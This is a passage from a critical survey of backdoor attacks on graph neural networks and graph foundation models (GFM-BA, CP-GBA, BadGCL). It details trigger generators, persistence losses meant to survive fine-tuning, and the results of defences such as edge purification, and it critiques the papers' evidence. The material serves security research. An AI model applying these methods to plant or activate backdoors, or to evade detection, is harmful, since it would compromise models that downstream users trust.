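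An attacker who acts before the release therefore has no downstream labels and does not know what the classes will be. Node features also differ between domains, so a trigger that looks ordinary in a graph of research papers may stand out in a graph of products. Finally, the attacker cannot stop the user from fine-tuning the encoder, which may erase the backdoor.

In *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024) partly solved the label problem. Their attack, CrossBA, trains an encoder together with one shared three-node trigger, so that any graph containing the trigger gets an embedding close to the trigger's own and far from the clean graph's. A downstream classifier will then usually put all triggered graphs in the same class, but the attacker can't choose which one. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting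 Graph Foundation Models* (November 2025) presents GFM-BA, an attack meant to give the attacker that choice, adapt the trigger to each node and survive fine-tuning.

### Choosing target embeddings without labels

GFM-BA replaces CrossBA's single target with 500 target embeddings, called prototypes. The attacker runs the encoder on the pre-training graphs and selects node embeddings by farthest point sampling, which starts from any embedding and repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest selected embedding. For example, if the embeddings lie at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11 on a line and sampling starts at 0, it picks 11 next, then 2. This method selects from small, remote groups early, whereas random sampling would mostly pick from the large groups.

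The attacker hopes that every class the user later defines will contain at least one prototype. The GFM-BA paper supports this with a proposition that farthest point sampling covers more classes when the classes lie farther apart. The proof has a gap because it relies on the claim that better separation makes every pick at least as likely to come from a new class. If the early picks have already covered all the classes, later picks cannot find another. The conclusion is still plausible, but it concerns the classes in the pre-training graphs and does not establish whether their embeddings will be spread over the classes of a different graph.

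### The trigger generator and its two main losses

The trigger is again a fully connected subgraph of three nodes, and all three have the same features. An MLP computes these from the features $x_i$ of the target node and the chosen prototype $e_j$:

$$x_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([x_i \,\|\, e_j])$$

The double bar means that the two vectors are joined end to end. Like UGBA's generator, this one does not use the target node's neighbours. It also cannot vary the trigger's edges, so it adapts the trigger only through one feature vector.

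Two losses train the generator to make triggers that work and triggers that blend in:

$$L_{eff} = -\,\mathbb{E}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(G \oplus_i g_{ij}),\, e_j\big), \qquad L_{ste} = -\,\mathbb{E}\;\mathrm{sim}(x_i,\, x_{ij})$$

Here $\phi$ is the pre-trained encoder, $G \oplus_i g_{ij}$ is a pre-training graph with the trigger attached to node $i$, and sim is cosine similarity. Both averages cover graphs, nodes and prototypes. The effectiveness loss $L_{eff}$ moves the triggered embedding towards the prototype, which replaces a target label. The stealth loss $L_{ste}$ makes the trigger's features similar to those of the node it attaches to.

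Because $L_{eff}$ compares only directions, a triggered embedding can point the same way as its prototype and still be assigned a different class. Suppose the prototype is (10, 0), the triggered embedding is (1, 0), and the user's classifier assigns the target class when the first coordinate exceeds 3. The cosine similarity is 1, but the attack fails. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) identify this weakness of cosine similarity when the classifier is unknown. Their attack subtracts the distance between the two embeddings from the similarity.

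### The persistence loss

In a preliminary test, the GFM-BA researchers pre-trained a two-layer GCN on four graphs and fine-tuned it on Cora for 500 passes. Most weights hardly moved and a few changed a lot. A trigger whose effect does not depend on those few weights should survive fine-tuning, so the attacker simulates changes to them while training the generator:

1. Blend pairs of pre-training graphs to imitate the unknown downstream graph.
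2. Estimate how much the pre-training loss on the blended graphs would change if each weight were zero. This measure comes from research on pruning neural networks.
3. Add random noise to the weights with the highest scores. The standard deviation of the noise is 10% of each weight's size.
4. Repeat the noise five times and compute $L_{eff}$ with each of the five altered encoders.

The persistence loss is the variance of these five values plus their mean:

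$$L_{per} = \mathrm{Var}\big(L_{eff}^{(1)}, \dots, L_{eff}^{(5)}\big) + \mathrm{Mean}\big(L_{eff}^{(1)}, \dots, L_{eff}^{(5)}\big)$$

The variance term penalises triggers whose similarity to the prototype changes between altered encoders. Suppose there are three altered encoders instead of five, and one trigger has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 while another has 0.7 each time. Both have a mean loss of −0.7, but the uneven trigger has a variance of 0.08, which raises its total to −0.62, so the steady trigger is preferable. The generator minimises $L_{eff} + \alpha L_{ste} + \beta L_{per}$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.1 in every main experiment.

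The simulation alters the weights that matter most to the pre-training loss, which are not necessarily the ones that fine-tuning changes most. Its noise is also random, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights in a consistent direction for as long as the user trains. The paper includes a proposition that some changes to the weights leave the output for some input unaffected, to a first approximation, but it does not show that such an input can also reach the chosen prototype.

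### An attack on an unaltered encoder

GFM-BA never changes the encoder. Its threat model describes an attacker who controls the pre-training and releases a compromised model, but its training algorithm takes a finished encoder, keeps the weights frozen and outputs only the trigger generator. The GFM-BA paper describes this as activating backdoor logic already present in the encoder, but the attacker has not planted a backdoor there, so this is an evasion attack. The paper says that CrossBA degenerates into an evasion attack because CrossBA cannot control the label, although CrossBA does retrain the encoder.

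This means that someone with no role in the pre-training could attack an honest publisher's model, given its weights and suitable graphs for training the generator. Downloading from a trusted source or inspecting the encoder for tampering would not protect the user. "Persistence" also has a different meaning here, because the attack implants no association that fine-tuning could erase. Fine-tuning can only move the encoder away from the version that the attacker used to design the triggers.

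It also follows that GFM-BA cannot lower clean accuracy, so its accuracy figures are also those of a clean model. Compared with these figures, CrossBA's retraining lowers clean accuracy by an average of 17 points on one of the three victim models and by 1 to 2 points on the others.

### Target-uncontrolled and target-controlled attacks

The researchers attacked three GFMs. GCOPE connects its pre-training graphs through virtual nodes, MDGPT adapts to a new domain with two kinds of prompt, and SAMGPT adds learned tokens that describe each domain's structure. They used three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed) and two graphs of products that Amazon customers often buy together (Photo and Computers). For each test, they pre-trained on four graphs and tested the attack on the fifth, using five labelled examples to adapt the model (the "5-shot" setting). The pre-training data always included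 at least one graph of the same kind as the test graph, so no test involved a wholly new domain, the case that is supposed to make GFMs hard to attack.

In a target-uncontrolled attack, the triggered nodes must all end up in one class, but any class will do. The attacker can use any prototype and needs no information about the user's labels or classifier. In a target-controlled attack, the attacker chooses the class. This requires feedback from the deployed model, because the attacker has to try triggers for different prototypes and see which one produces the desired class. In both cases, the attacker has to read the features of each target node to generate its trigger.

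The GFM-BA paper assumes that "a few trial queries" are enough, but does not report how many the attacks used. If the prototypes were spread evenly over the ten classes of the Computers dataset, trying them at random would take ten attempts on average to find one for a given class. For a class with only 1% of the prototypes, it would take about a hundred. The feedback may also be indirect. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker publishes dummy papers that cite a target paper and then watches a public ranking, which would not show the class the model assigned.

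The table shows average success rates over the five graphs.

| Victim model | CrossBA, uncontrolled | GFM-BA, uncontrolled | CrossBA, controlled | GFM-BA, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 90.8% | 97.5% | 16.3% | 88.5% |
| SAMGPT | 96.8% | 100% | 17.0% | 99.96% |
| MDGPT | 90.4% | 99.5% | 16.2% | 97.4% |

The large gap in the target-controlled scenario comes from how the scenario is scored. Each CrossBA rate there, and its standard deviation, equals the target-uncontrolled value divided by the number of classes. CrossBA always produces the same class, so on Cora, which has seven classes, it succeeds for one requested class and fails for the other six, and its rate drops from 100% to 14.29%. GFM-BA had 500 targets and could try them out, while CrossBA had one target and no trials. An attacker could train a shared trigger for each prototype and choose among those, so this result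 is evidence for having several targets, not for adapting the trigger to each node.

The target-uncontrolled scenario is better for comparing the triggers. GFM-BA leads CrossBA by about 6 points on average there, and the two tie at 100% in six of the fifteen combinations of model and graph. The biggest differences are on Photo and Computers, whose test sets contain only 100 nodes each.

The other baselines are GCBA_R and GCBA_M, which Lyu and colleagues adapted from an earlier attack on contrastive learning. Both cluster the clean embeddings and use a cluster centre as the target. GCBA_R picks the centre at random, and GCBA_M picks the one farthest from the others. GCBA_R averaged 36% on GCOPE and 64% on SAMGPT, while GCBA_M averaged 42% and 69%. Lyu and colleagues did not apply either method to MDGPT.

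### Purification and the static trigger

The researchers tested concealment by removing every edge between nodes with a cosine similarity below 0.1. UGBA was designed to pass edge pruning of this kind. The success rates given here are averages for the target-uncontrolled scenario.

| Victim model | CrossBA, before → after | GFM-BA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 90.8% → 63.3% | 97.5% → 100% |
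| SAMGPT | 96.8% → 67.7% | 100% → 87.7% |
| MDGPT | 90.4% → 50.1% | 99.5% → 86.8% |

GFM-BA's lead grew from about 6 points to 31. On GCOPE, the defence slightly helped the attack, possibly by removing genuine neighbours that had diluted the trigger. The paper does not report how purification affects clean accuracy.

CrossBA differs from GFM-BA in more than its fixed trigger, so the ablation study gives a more direct test of adaptation. It replaces the generated triggers with one static trigger for all nodes and applies purification, using SAMGPT on Photo and Computers. The static trigger did worse. The paper plots these results as bars without printed values, but CrossBA's results in the same settings suggest how large the effect might be. CrossBA trailed GFM-BA by 3 points on Photo and 8 on Computers before purification, and by 18 and 34 points after it.

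This supports the main lesson of UGBA, that computing a trigger for each node helps mostly because the trigger can resemble that node. The researchers ran the ablation only with purification, so it does not show that a static trigger is weaker without a defence. Purification also checks the same quantity that $L_{ste}$ optimises, and a threshold of 0.1 is lenient. Even so, more than a tenth of GFM-BA's attacks failed on SAMGPT and MDGPT, probably because some generated features did not reach a similarity of 0.1. A stricter threshold would presumably stop more attacks but also remove more genuine edges.

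The prototype ablation is less informative. It uses a random target embedding in the target-controlled scenario, and the success rate falls. But a single random target would usually lead to the wrong class, regardless of how well farthest point sampling works. Comparing 500 sampled prototypes with 500 randomly chosen node embeddings, using the same number of queries, would show whether the sampling method matters.

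### Success before and after fine-tuning

For the persistence test, the researchers fine-tuned the SAMGPT and MDGPT encoders on three graphs at a learning rate of 0.001. The success rates are again for the target-uncontrolled scenario.

| Victim and graph | GCBA_R | GCBA_M | CrossBA | GFM-BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, Cora | 61.7% → 52.2% | 61.4% → 54.6% | 95.2% → 90.5% | 100% → 98.7% |
| SAMGPT, Photo | 52.0% → 38.8% | 57.4% → 44.4% | 96.8% → 87.4% | 100% → 96.0% |
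| SAMGPT, Computers | 66.6% → 28.8% | 68.0% → 40.6% | 92.0% → 91.4% | 100% → 98.6% |
| MDGPT, Cora | – | – | 95.1% → 93.8% | 100% → 99.3% |
| MDGPT, Photo | – | – | 82.6% → 78.0% | 98.4% → 97.8% |
| MDGPT, Computers | – | – | 82.0% → 79.6% | 99.2% → 98.4% |

(For the two GCBA variants on Computers, the paper lists drops of only 6.6 and 5.6 points. Those figures match the starting values for GCOPE, not SAMGPT, so one of its tables contains an error.)

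After fine-tuning, GFM-BA's success rate fell by an average of 1.5 points and CrossBA's by 3.9. The difference is small, given that CrossBA's results after fine-tuning have standard deviations of 8 to 17 points over five runs. On Computers with SAMGPT, CrossBA's rate fell less than GFM-BA's. CrossBA has no loss term for surviving fine-tuning and still kept nearly all its success, so the test was probably too mild to show much about persistence. In the third ablation, the researchers removed $L_{per}$ and fine-tuned SAMGPT on Photo and Computers. The success rate was lower without this term, but these results too appear only as unlabelled bars. With the term, GFM-BA's success rate fell by 4 points on Photo and 1.4 on Computers.

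The researchers tried one fine-tuning method and one learning rate, with very few labelled examples. The paper does not state or vary the number of passes in the persistence test. A company with thousands of labelled nodes could change the encoder much more. The test omits GCOPE, although the paper gives it as an example of a model that users adapt by fine-tuning. GTA survived full tuning on thousands of molecules, but its attacker had the advantage of labelled data.

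Research on language models has used a harder test, in which backdoored models are fine-tuned on one task after another. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report that their attack kept over 99% of its effect under this test. Their method does implant a backdoor in the weights, so the result does not carry over to GFM-BA, but a similar sequence of tasks would test GFM-BA's persistence loss more rigorously.

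### Defences and follow-up work in 2026

Purification is the only defence tested in the GFM-BA experiments, and it was not designed for foundation models. The training-time defences of 2026 are also poorly suited to this attack, because they are meant to detect poisoned nodes in the user's training graph and GFM-BA puts none there. According to *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, CoGBD gives nearly equal weight to all nodes when the training graph is clean and is about as accurate as an ordinary GCN. It would therefore train a normal model, on which GFM-BA's triggers could still work.

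Checking new inputs seems more promising. The three trigger nodes have identical features and are connected to each other, so two of them have a similarity of exactly 1 to the average of their neighbours' features, unless their own features are all zero. Clean nodes on Cora have far lower similarity. A check for unusually low similarity would miss these trigger nodes, but a check for unusually high similarity, such as Liu and colleagues' SimGuard detector, might find them easily. An attacker could respond by varying the three nodes' features, which the current generator cannot do.

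Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, studied attacks on six other GFMs without access to training. In the most favourable cases, changing the input features, edges or text removed at least half of the correct predictions on three of the six. They distinguish their work from backdoor attacks such as GFM-BA, which they say require poisoning or fine-tuning. But GFM-BA's algorithm does neither, so the results are more relevant to it than Kumar and Mishra suggest.

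Their attempts to harden the models failed once the attacker knew the defence. For example, standardising the embeddings of a model called GraphAny reduced the relative loss of accuracy from the attack from 38% to 11%, but an attacker who took this into account brought the loss back up to 39%. Detection worked better on two models, where they could separate attacked from clean inputs almost perfectly by measuring how far each input's internal representation was from those of clean inputs. On a third model, ZeroG, which uses text embeddings with many more effective dimensions, the same test caught only 8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

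It is uncertain whether this test would catch GFM-BA. The generator targets the embedding of a real node, which may look normal. But that node comes from a pre-training graph, and farthest point sampling tends to select remote embeddings, so the triggered node may be far from everything in the user's graph. In *SA²GFM*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead built a GFM to withstand random noise and adversarial perturbations, so it would be a natural model to test with GFM-BA's triggers.

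Another limit of GFM-BA is that the attacker has to create nodes with exactly the numerical features its generator outputs. Many GFMs compute node features from text, so the attacker would have to write text that produces those numbers. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) showed, with an attack on prompt tuning, that text can also carry a trigger itself.

Lin and colleagues addressed both points in August 2026 with STAG, an attack on GFMs that match graph embeddings to text embeddings. The attacker poisons a public graph and also publishes the text encoder that the victim uses. A generator computes the ideal trigger features from the target node's text. A language model then writes five readable descriptions in the style of the target class, and the attacker uses the one whose embedding is closest to those features as the text for the trigger nodes. A fixed phrase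 added to the target node's own text acts as a further trigger. STAG succeeded on at least 92.4% of nodes in each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Under each of three existing defences, its success rate averaged at least 95.2% across the three models. The test conditions favoured the attacker, with a poisoning rate of 40% and eight-node triggers.

CrossBA averaged only 42% in the same tests. In a separate analysis on Cora, a graph trigger alone brought 6% of attacked nodes closer to the target class than to their own, compared with 97% for STAG. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training, which keeps matching the poisoned node to its unchanged text and so pulls the embedding back. That explanation would not apply to GFM-BA, because its triggers never take part in training. Lin and colleagues cite GFM-BA but did not include it in their comparisons, so how well it works on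 text-based models is unknown. They also leave effective defences against attacks on this matching of graphs and text as an open problem.

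## Learned triggers shared across inputs: CP-GBA and BadGCL

Two recent attacks learn their triggers by gradient descent without a generator. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (October 2025) introduced CP-GBA, which prepares a small set of triggers in advance and picks one for each victim node. BadGCL (2026) learns a single trigger and attaches it to every victim. If these attacks perform as well as generator-based attacks under equal conditions, attackers do not need to compute a new trigger for each input.

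### The criticism of generators

CP-GBA criticizes trigger generators on two grounds. First, a generator is usually a very small network that works from the victim node's own features, so its triggers vary little in structure and carry little information about the target class. Second, the attacker trains the generator against a single surrogate model. If the victim uses a different training method, the embedding space will be different and the triggers may have no effect.

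The same two researchers lead *Attack by Yourself*, where they made the complaint about small generators in December 2024, so the two papers are not independent support for it. Lyu and colleagues had also written that attacks designed for supervised training do not apply to prompt learning, but for a different reason: the encoder in their setting trains on unlabelled data, so the attacker has no labels to falsify.

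The CP-GBA paper reports evidence of poor transfer on Pubmed, where it trained GTA, UGBA and DPGBA against a supervised GCN and then tested them on other models. Against a supervised GAT, the attack success rates were between 88% and 93%. Against GraphPrompt, a prompt-learning method, they were 21% for GTA, 38% for UGBA and 20% for DPGBA, compared with 33% for guessing among three classes.

This shows that the triggers depend on the surrogate, but generation may not be the cause of this dependence. A single shared trigger optimised against the same GCN might fail in the same way, and the experiment did not test one.

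### A set of triggers taken from real subgraphs

CP-GBA starts from pieces of the training graph:

1. Train an ordinary two-layer GCN on the clean graph.
2. Start from labelled nodes of the target class and collect the nodes around each one until the sample has the size of a trigger.
3. Compute an embedding for each sampled subgraph and sort the embeddings into $K$ clusters.
4. Keep the most representative subgraph of each cluster. These $K$ subgraphs, with their real features and edges, are the initial triggers.

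The attacker later adjusts the triggers by gradient descent, but their number stays fixed. To attack a node, the attacker scores every trigger in the set:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h \in t_i} \mathrm{sim}(h_v, h)$$

Here $h_v$ is the victim's embedding, $t_i$ is the $i$-th trigger, which has $n$ nodes, and the sum runs over the embeddings $h$ of those nodes. The attacker attaches the trigger with the highest score.

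Suppose one trigger has two nodes with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and another has (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For a victim at (1, 0), the first trigger scores 0.9 and the second scores 0.3, so the victim receives the first. For a victim at (0, 1), the scores are reversed.

This rule is a weak form of adaptation, because the trigger a node receives still depends on that node. It uses more information than UGBA's generator, since an embedding also reflects the node's neighbours. Unlike a generator, though, it can only choose triggers already in the set.

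Reusing triggers across inputs lets the attacker prepare them in advance. The researchers give the example of an attacker who maintains groups of five malicious Facebook pages and links a suitable group to each target, instead of creating new pages with features computed for that target. However, reusing triggers leaves copies in the graph, which a detector such as SimGuard might find.

Using a set of triggers also addresses part of the concealment problem that gives generators an advantage. On Cora, a single trigger node can meet UGBA's similarity constraint for at most four papers with no words in common, but twenty triggers, each attached through one node, could cover up to 80.

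### Training with a frozen encoder and a learned prompt

The attacker optimises the set using a surrogate made up of a frozen encoder, a prompt $p$ and a classifier. The encoder is a three-layer GCN pre-trained on Cora with GRACE, a contrastive method. Training alternates between two loops.

In the inner loop, the triggers stay fixed while the prompt and the classifier learn to label clean nodes correctly and triggered nodes as the target class. In the outer loop, the prompt and the classifier stay fixed while the triggers change to reduce

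$$L_t = \sum_{v \in V_U} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_c(f_\theta(a(G_v \oplus p))),\, y_t\big) + \lambda L_{ste}$$

where $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, $G_v$ is the subgraph around node $v$, $a$ attaches the trigger that the rule selects, $f_\theta$ is the encoder and $f_c$ is the classifier. $L_{ste}$ is a similarity penalty like UGBA's. The first term covers all the unlabelled nodes, although the attacker poisons only some of them.

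A prompt and a trigger both change the encoder's input, so the researchers expect triggers trained alongside prompts to transfer as well as prompts do. Freezing the encoder may also help, since it then cannot adapt to the triggers.

Their theoretical argument does not establish this. They claim that a well-trained GNN can produce every possible embedding, so some graph must have an embedding that gives the desired prediction. The proof then assumes that this graph is the original graph plus a trigger. Even if a suitable graph exists, it may be impossible to produce by adding five nodes to the original, and a different encoder might need a different graph.

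### Results across training methods and defences

The main experiments cover supervised, contrastive and prompt-based victim models. The table gives attack success rates averaged over all three, first without a defence and then with the edge-dropping defence RIGBD. The Facebook graph here has 22,470 pages in four classes.

| Graph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% → 20% | 63% → 21% | 44% → 22% | 96% → 89% |
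| Pubmed | 68% → 24% | 70% → 39% | 67% → 45% | 96% → 90% |
| Facebook | 41% → 26% | 65% → 47% | 48% → 39% | 94% → 88% |
| OGB-arxiv | 24% → 17% | 70% → 42% | 73% → 60% | 92% → 91% |

CP-GBA leads by at least 19 points in every case, and its lead grows under RIGBD. These figures are averages, and the next table shows the large differences between training methods, with edge pruning applied. Pruning changes CP-GBA's average by no more than one point on any graph.

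| Graph and attack | Supervised | Contrastive | Prompt-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, UGBA | 69% | 49% | 22% |
| Cora, DPGBA | 72% | 13% | 59% |
| Cora, CP-GBA | 97% | 92% | 98% |
| Facebook, UGBA | 80% | 95% | 56% |
| Facebook, DPGBA | 80% | 21% | 51% |
| Facebook, CP-GBA | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 58% | 76% | 74% |
| OGB-arxiv, CP-GBA | 87% | 93% | 94% |

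Both generators transfer poorly between training methods on Cora. On OGB-arxiv, however, they succeed more often against victims trained with unfamiliar methods than against supervised victims. Poor transfer is therefore not a general property of generators.

The generators also do badly against supervised victims, the setting they were designed for. In the CP-GBA tests, UGBA's success rate against supervised victims with pruning is 69% on Cora and 60% on OGB-arxiv, whereas Dai and colleagues measured 98.9% and 93.1%. The CP-GBA tests include more architectures, but UGBA had also worked against two of the more robust ones in its original evaluation. Fewer poisoned nodes could explain the drop, but the CP-GBA paper does not give their number and describes its set-up only as similar to DPGBA's. Whatever the reason, part of CP-GBA's lead does not come from changing the victim's training method.

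Some of the high success rates are also misleading. On Pubmed with contrastive training, GTA and the fixed subgraph both reached 100% success under pruning, but the victim's accuracy fell from 84% to 20%, which is worse than guessing. The victim was probably predicting the target class for every node, with or without a trigger. Prompt-based victims are inaccurate even without an attack. On Cora, the clean model is about 30% accurate, roughly what always predicting the largest class would achieve.

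The defence results also need caution, because CP-GBA may never have been tested against an outlier detector. The researchers list outlier detection as one of their three defences and report that at least 91% of CP-GBA's attacks still succeed under it, but their appendix describes Prune+LD under that name. The numbers also fit Prune+LD better. UGBA keeps a success rate between 47% and 73% in these tests, whereas actual outlier detection reduced it to zero in the DPGBA tests.

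CP-GBA's tests also do not include the defences from 2026, such as the homophily-based one in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*. Its triggers begin as real neighbourhoods, so they might be harder for that defence to detect than generated ones, at least if optimisation does not change them much.

### How much of CP-GBA's lead comes from the surrogate

The "unseen" training methods in CP-GBA's tests were not entirely unseen, because its surrogate contains elements of all three methods that the victims use. Unlike the surrogates used for the generators, it combines an encoder trained by contrastive learning, a learned prompt and a classifier trained on labels. GRACE, which supplied the encoder, is also one of the two contrastive methods tested. The prompt-based victims, like the surrogate, use an encoder pre-trained on Cora.

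One experiment controls for this by keeping the trigger set and changing how the surrogate learns.

| Surrogate | Cora | Pubmed | Facebook | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised GCN | 83.7% | 86.9% | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| Contrastive (GRACE) | 91.5% | 87.8% | 85.2% | 83.2% |
| Prompt (GraphPrompt) | 94.9% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Prompt (GPF) | 73.8% | 93.3% | 90.1% | 88.6% |

Averaged over the four graphs, CP-GBA leads UGBA by about 25 points when the surrogate is trained with GraphPrompt and by about 15 when it is a supervised GCN, so the choice of surrogate would account for roughly 10 points of the lead. Prompt training is not always better than supervised training, since GPF did worse on Cora.

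However, it is unclear which victims these figures cover. The attack success rates are close to the averages over all training methods, but the clean accuracies differ from row to row and match those of victims trained the same way as the surrogate. If the researchers tested each surrogate only on such victims, the table does not measure transfer.

The remaining 15 points could come from several sources. CP-GBA's triggers start from target-class subgraphs. Trigger size may also matter, because CP-GBA's success rate rises with trigger size up to five nodes, while the original UGBA and DPGBA tests used three. The paper does not give the size used for the generators here. The attacks may also differ in how they choose which nodes to poison, since CP-GBA's method section describes a random choice but its algorithm uses UGBA's clustering.

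Changing the number of triggers from 20 to 100 made almost no difference on Cora. A larger set should allow a closer match between trigger and victim, so this suggests that choosing the trigger matters little, though 20 triggers may already offer enough choice. The researchers report no test with a single trigger or with triggers assigned at random from the set. They also did not train a generator with the frozen encoder and prompt, which would show whether generators themselves transfer poorly or were just trained with the wrong surrogate.

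### BadGCL: one trigger for a model that keeps learning

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies graph continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks, each adding new classes. Training on a new task tends to erase what the model learned earlier. To limit this, some systems replay a compact record of old data, some penalise changes that would affect old tasks, and others keep separate parameters for each task.

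BadGCL's attacker controls training during the first task, including the loss and the weight updates, but has no part in later tasks, which are all clean. This attacker has more power than CP-GBA's, who can only poison data.

BadGCL's trigger consists of one table of node features $X_\Delta$ and one table of edge scores $A_\Delta$, and the attacker adds the same resulting subgraph to every victim. The method does not use the victim's features at attack time. BadGCL resembles BL-II, the optimised shared trigger of 2021, in this respect, but it has extra losses to make the backdoor last.

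The attacker trains a clean model on the first task, freezes it and optimises the trigger. A short round of fine-tuning then implants the backdoor. Besides the usual classification loss, the trigger has to satisfy a gradient loss:

$$L_{MI} = -\log \frac{\exp(q_0/\tau)}{\sum_{r=0}^{R}\exp(q_r/\tau)}$$

Here $q_0$ is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. The other $q_r$ compare the backdoor gradient with clean gradients from random parts of the data, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. If updates that help the old task also help the backdoor, a system that protects the old task should also preserve the backdoor.

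The direction of the clean gradient may not be very informative, because by the end of clean training it is close to zero and what remains could be mostly noise. Li and colleagues' own theory relies on the clean loss being at its minimum at this point.

Another loss trains the trigger to shift the victim's embedding in a similar direction and by a similar amount after each round of message passing. Removing this loss lowered the final success rate on CoraFull, a larger citation graph, from 98.7% to 92.5% in the harder of the two test settings.

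### The density penalty

BadGCL starts with a densely connected trigger, because dense triggers activate reliably, and then pushes the density towards a chosen value $\rho$:

$$R_{str} = \left(\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\sigma(A_{ij}) - \rho\right)^2$$

The trigger has $m$ nodes, and $\sigma$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. After training, the attacker keeps the edges whose value exceeds 0.5. In a three-node trigger with all nine values at 0.9 and a target of 0.5, the penalty is 0.16. If five values move to 1 and four to 0, the penalty falls to 0.003.

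The penalty does not guarantee a sparse trigger. If all nine values are 0.51, the penalty is only 0.0001, yet every edge passes the threshold and the trigger is a complete graph. Li and colleagues do not report how many edges the final triggers have.

The penalty does help the attack withstand defences. On CoraFull, RIGBD lowered the success rate from 98.7% to 94.2% with the penalty and from 98.5% to 69.8% without it. When no defence was used, the penalty made almost no difference. A²GBD, a 2026 defence that cuts edges and smooths the features of suspicious nodes, was the most effective against the full attack, but it still left a success rate of 89.4% and reduced clean accuracy by 9 percentage points.

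### Attack success as tasks accumulate

In the easier of the two test settings, the model is told which task a test node belongs to and chooses between two classes, so guessing gives about 50%. In the harder one, it chooses among all the classes it has learned so far. Each cell gives the final success rate in the easier setting, then the harder one, for PDGNNs, a system that replays compressed records of old neighbourhoods.

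| Dataset | Tasks | Fixed subgraph | GTA | UGBA | BadGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | 35 | 55% / 3% | 50% / 3% | 54% / 3% | 99.5% / 98.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 20 | 54% / 5% | 52% / 5% | 60% / 5% | 99.0% / 95.7% |
| Reddit | 20 | 58% / 5% | 60% / 5% | 60% / 5% | 98.2% / 95.5% |
| OGB-products | 23 | 53% / 4% | 49% / 4% | 53% / 4% | 96.7% / 95.3% |

Nearly all the attacks started at about 100% success. During later training, the generated triggers lost as much as the fixed subgraph did, so adapting the trigger to each input gave no protection. BadGCL's shared trigger stayed above 94% on every replay-based and penalty-based system tested. It stayed at 100% on systems with separate parameters for each task, as expected if later tasks cannot overwrite the first.

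These results do not show that shared triggers are better than generated ones, because only BadGCL had losses designed for persistence. P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues' attack on language models, also aims at persistence, and a version adapted to graphs kept between 58% and 68% in the harder setting of the table. BadGCL's persistence also became weak when Li and colleagues switched off the gradient loss on OGB-products. The losses seem to matter more than whether the trigger is shared.

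Another problem with the comparison is that the other attacks sharply reduce the model's overall accuracy. On CoraFull in the harder setting, an unpoisoned PDGNNs model ends with an average accuracy of 78% over all tasks. BadGCL leaves it at 78%, but the fixed subgraph, GTA and UGBA reduce it to between 14% and 16%. A small amount of poison in the first of 35 tasks should not make a model lose most of its accuracy on the other 34, which were clean. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to damage done during poisoning. If the model can no longer perform its ordinary tasks, the backdoor's disappearance is weak evidence about the trigger.

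BadGCL's persistence may also be partly due to evasion. BadGCL first trains its trigger to fool the frozen clean model, before any backdoor exists, and the continual-learning system is then designed to preserve that model's behaviour on the first task. A model that never received the poisoned update might therefore remain vulnerable to the same trigger, but Li and colleagues do not report testing one.

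The 2021 test of BL-II against GTA is still the best-controlled comparison between shared and generated triggers. For BadGCL, a comparable test would be to train a generator with the same losses on the same first task.

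## Triggers limited by what the data allows

A GNN receives a graph, but an attacker usually has to change what the graph represents, such as a molecule, an app or a set of accounts. GTA's generator can join any two nodes in the trigger and give them any features, so the resulting graph may represent something that can't exist. For example, a carbon atom normally forms four bonds. If the generator gives it six, the GNN still processes the graph and may well output the target class, but chemists can't make the compound and ordinary chemistry software will fail to load it.

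### Changing a graph and changing the object behind it

Xi and colleagues distinguish graph-space attacks, where the attacker edits the graph directly, from input-space attacks, where the attacker edits the original object and the victim's software converts it into a graph. An input-space attack only works if some change to the object produces the desired change to the graph and the altered object still serves its purpose.

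If a differentiable function $\rho$ measures how well a graph obeys the rules, the attacker can add a penalty to the generator's loss:

$$\ell_{reg} = \mathbb{E}_G\; \Delta\big(\rho(G),\, \rho(m(G; g_t))\big)$$

The generator can be penalised for triggers that change the graph's score. If $\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the scores before and after the trigger, a change from 1.0 to 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.4. The penalty discourages invalid graphs but does not rule them out. Restricting the generator to changes that are certain to be valid guarantees valid graphs, but leaves fewer triggers to choose from.

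Xi and colleagues tested GTA under such limits in 2021 on Android apps, which a GNN classified as malicious or harmless from their call graphs. When the attack could change only the graph's structure, requiring the app to keep working lowered the attack success rate from 97.2% to 94.3%. When the attack could also change features, the rate fell from 100% to 96.2%. In both cases, the requirement also lowered clean accuracy by about one extra percentage point.

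These losses are small but imprecisely measured. The percentages would fit a test set of only 106 apps, and the differences would then be three and four apps. Xi and colleagues credit the small loss to GTA's ability to adapt its triggers, but they don't report results for a shared trigger under the same limits.

Apps also suit the attacker, who can rewrite one and then check that it runs. Xi and colleagues concede that other data are harder. Directly modifying biometric data such as fingerprints may be impossible. For molecules, it is hard to verify that a given graph has a corresponding compound. In a social network, the attacker may control only a few accounts, and the network's normal growth may cancel out the effect of fake relationships. Most of GTA's graph-classification results come from molecules, and those tests did not check whether the altered graphs were valid.

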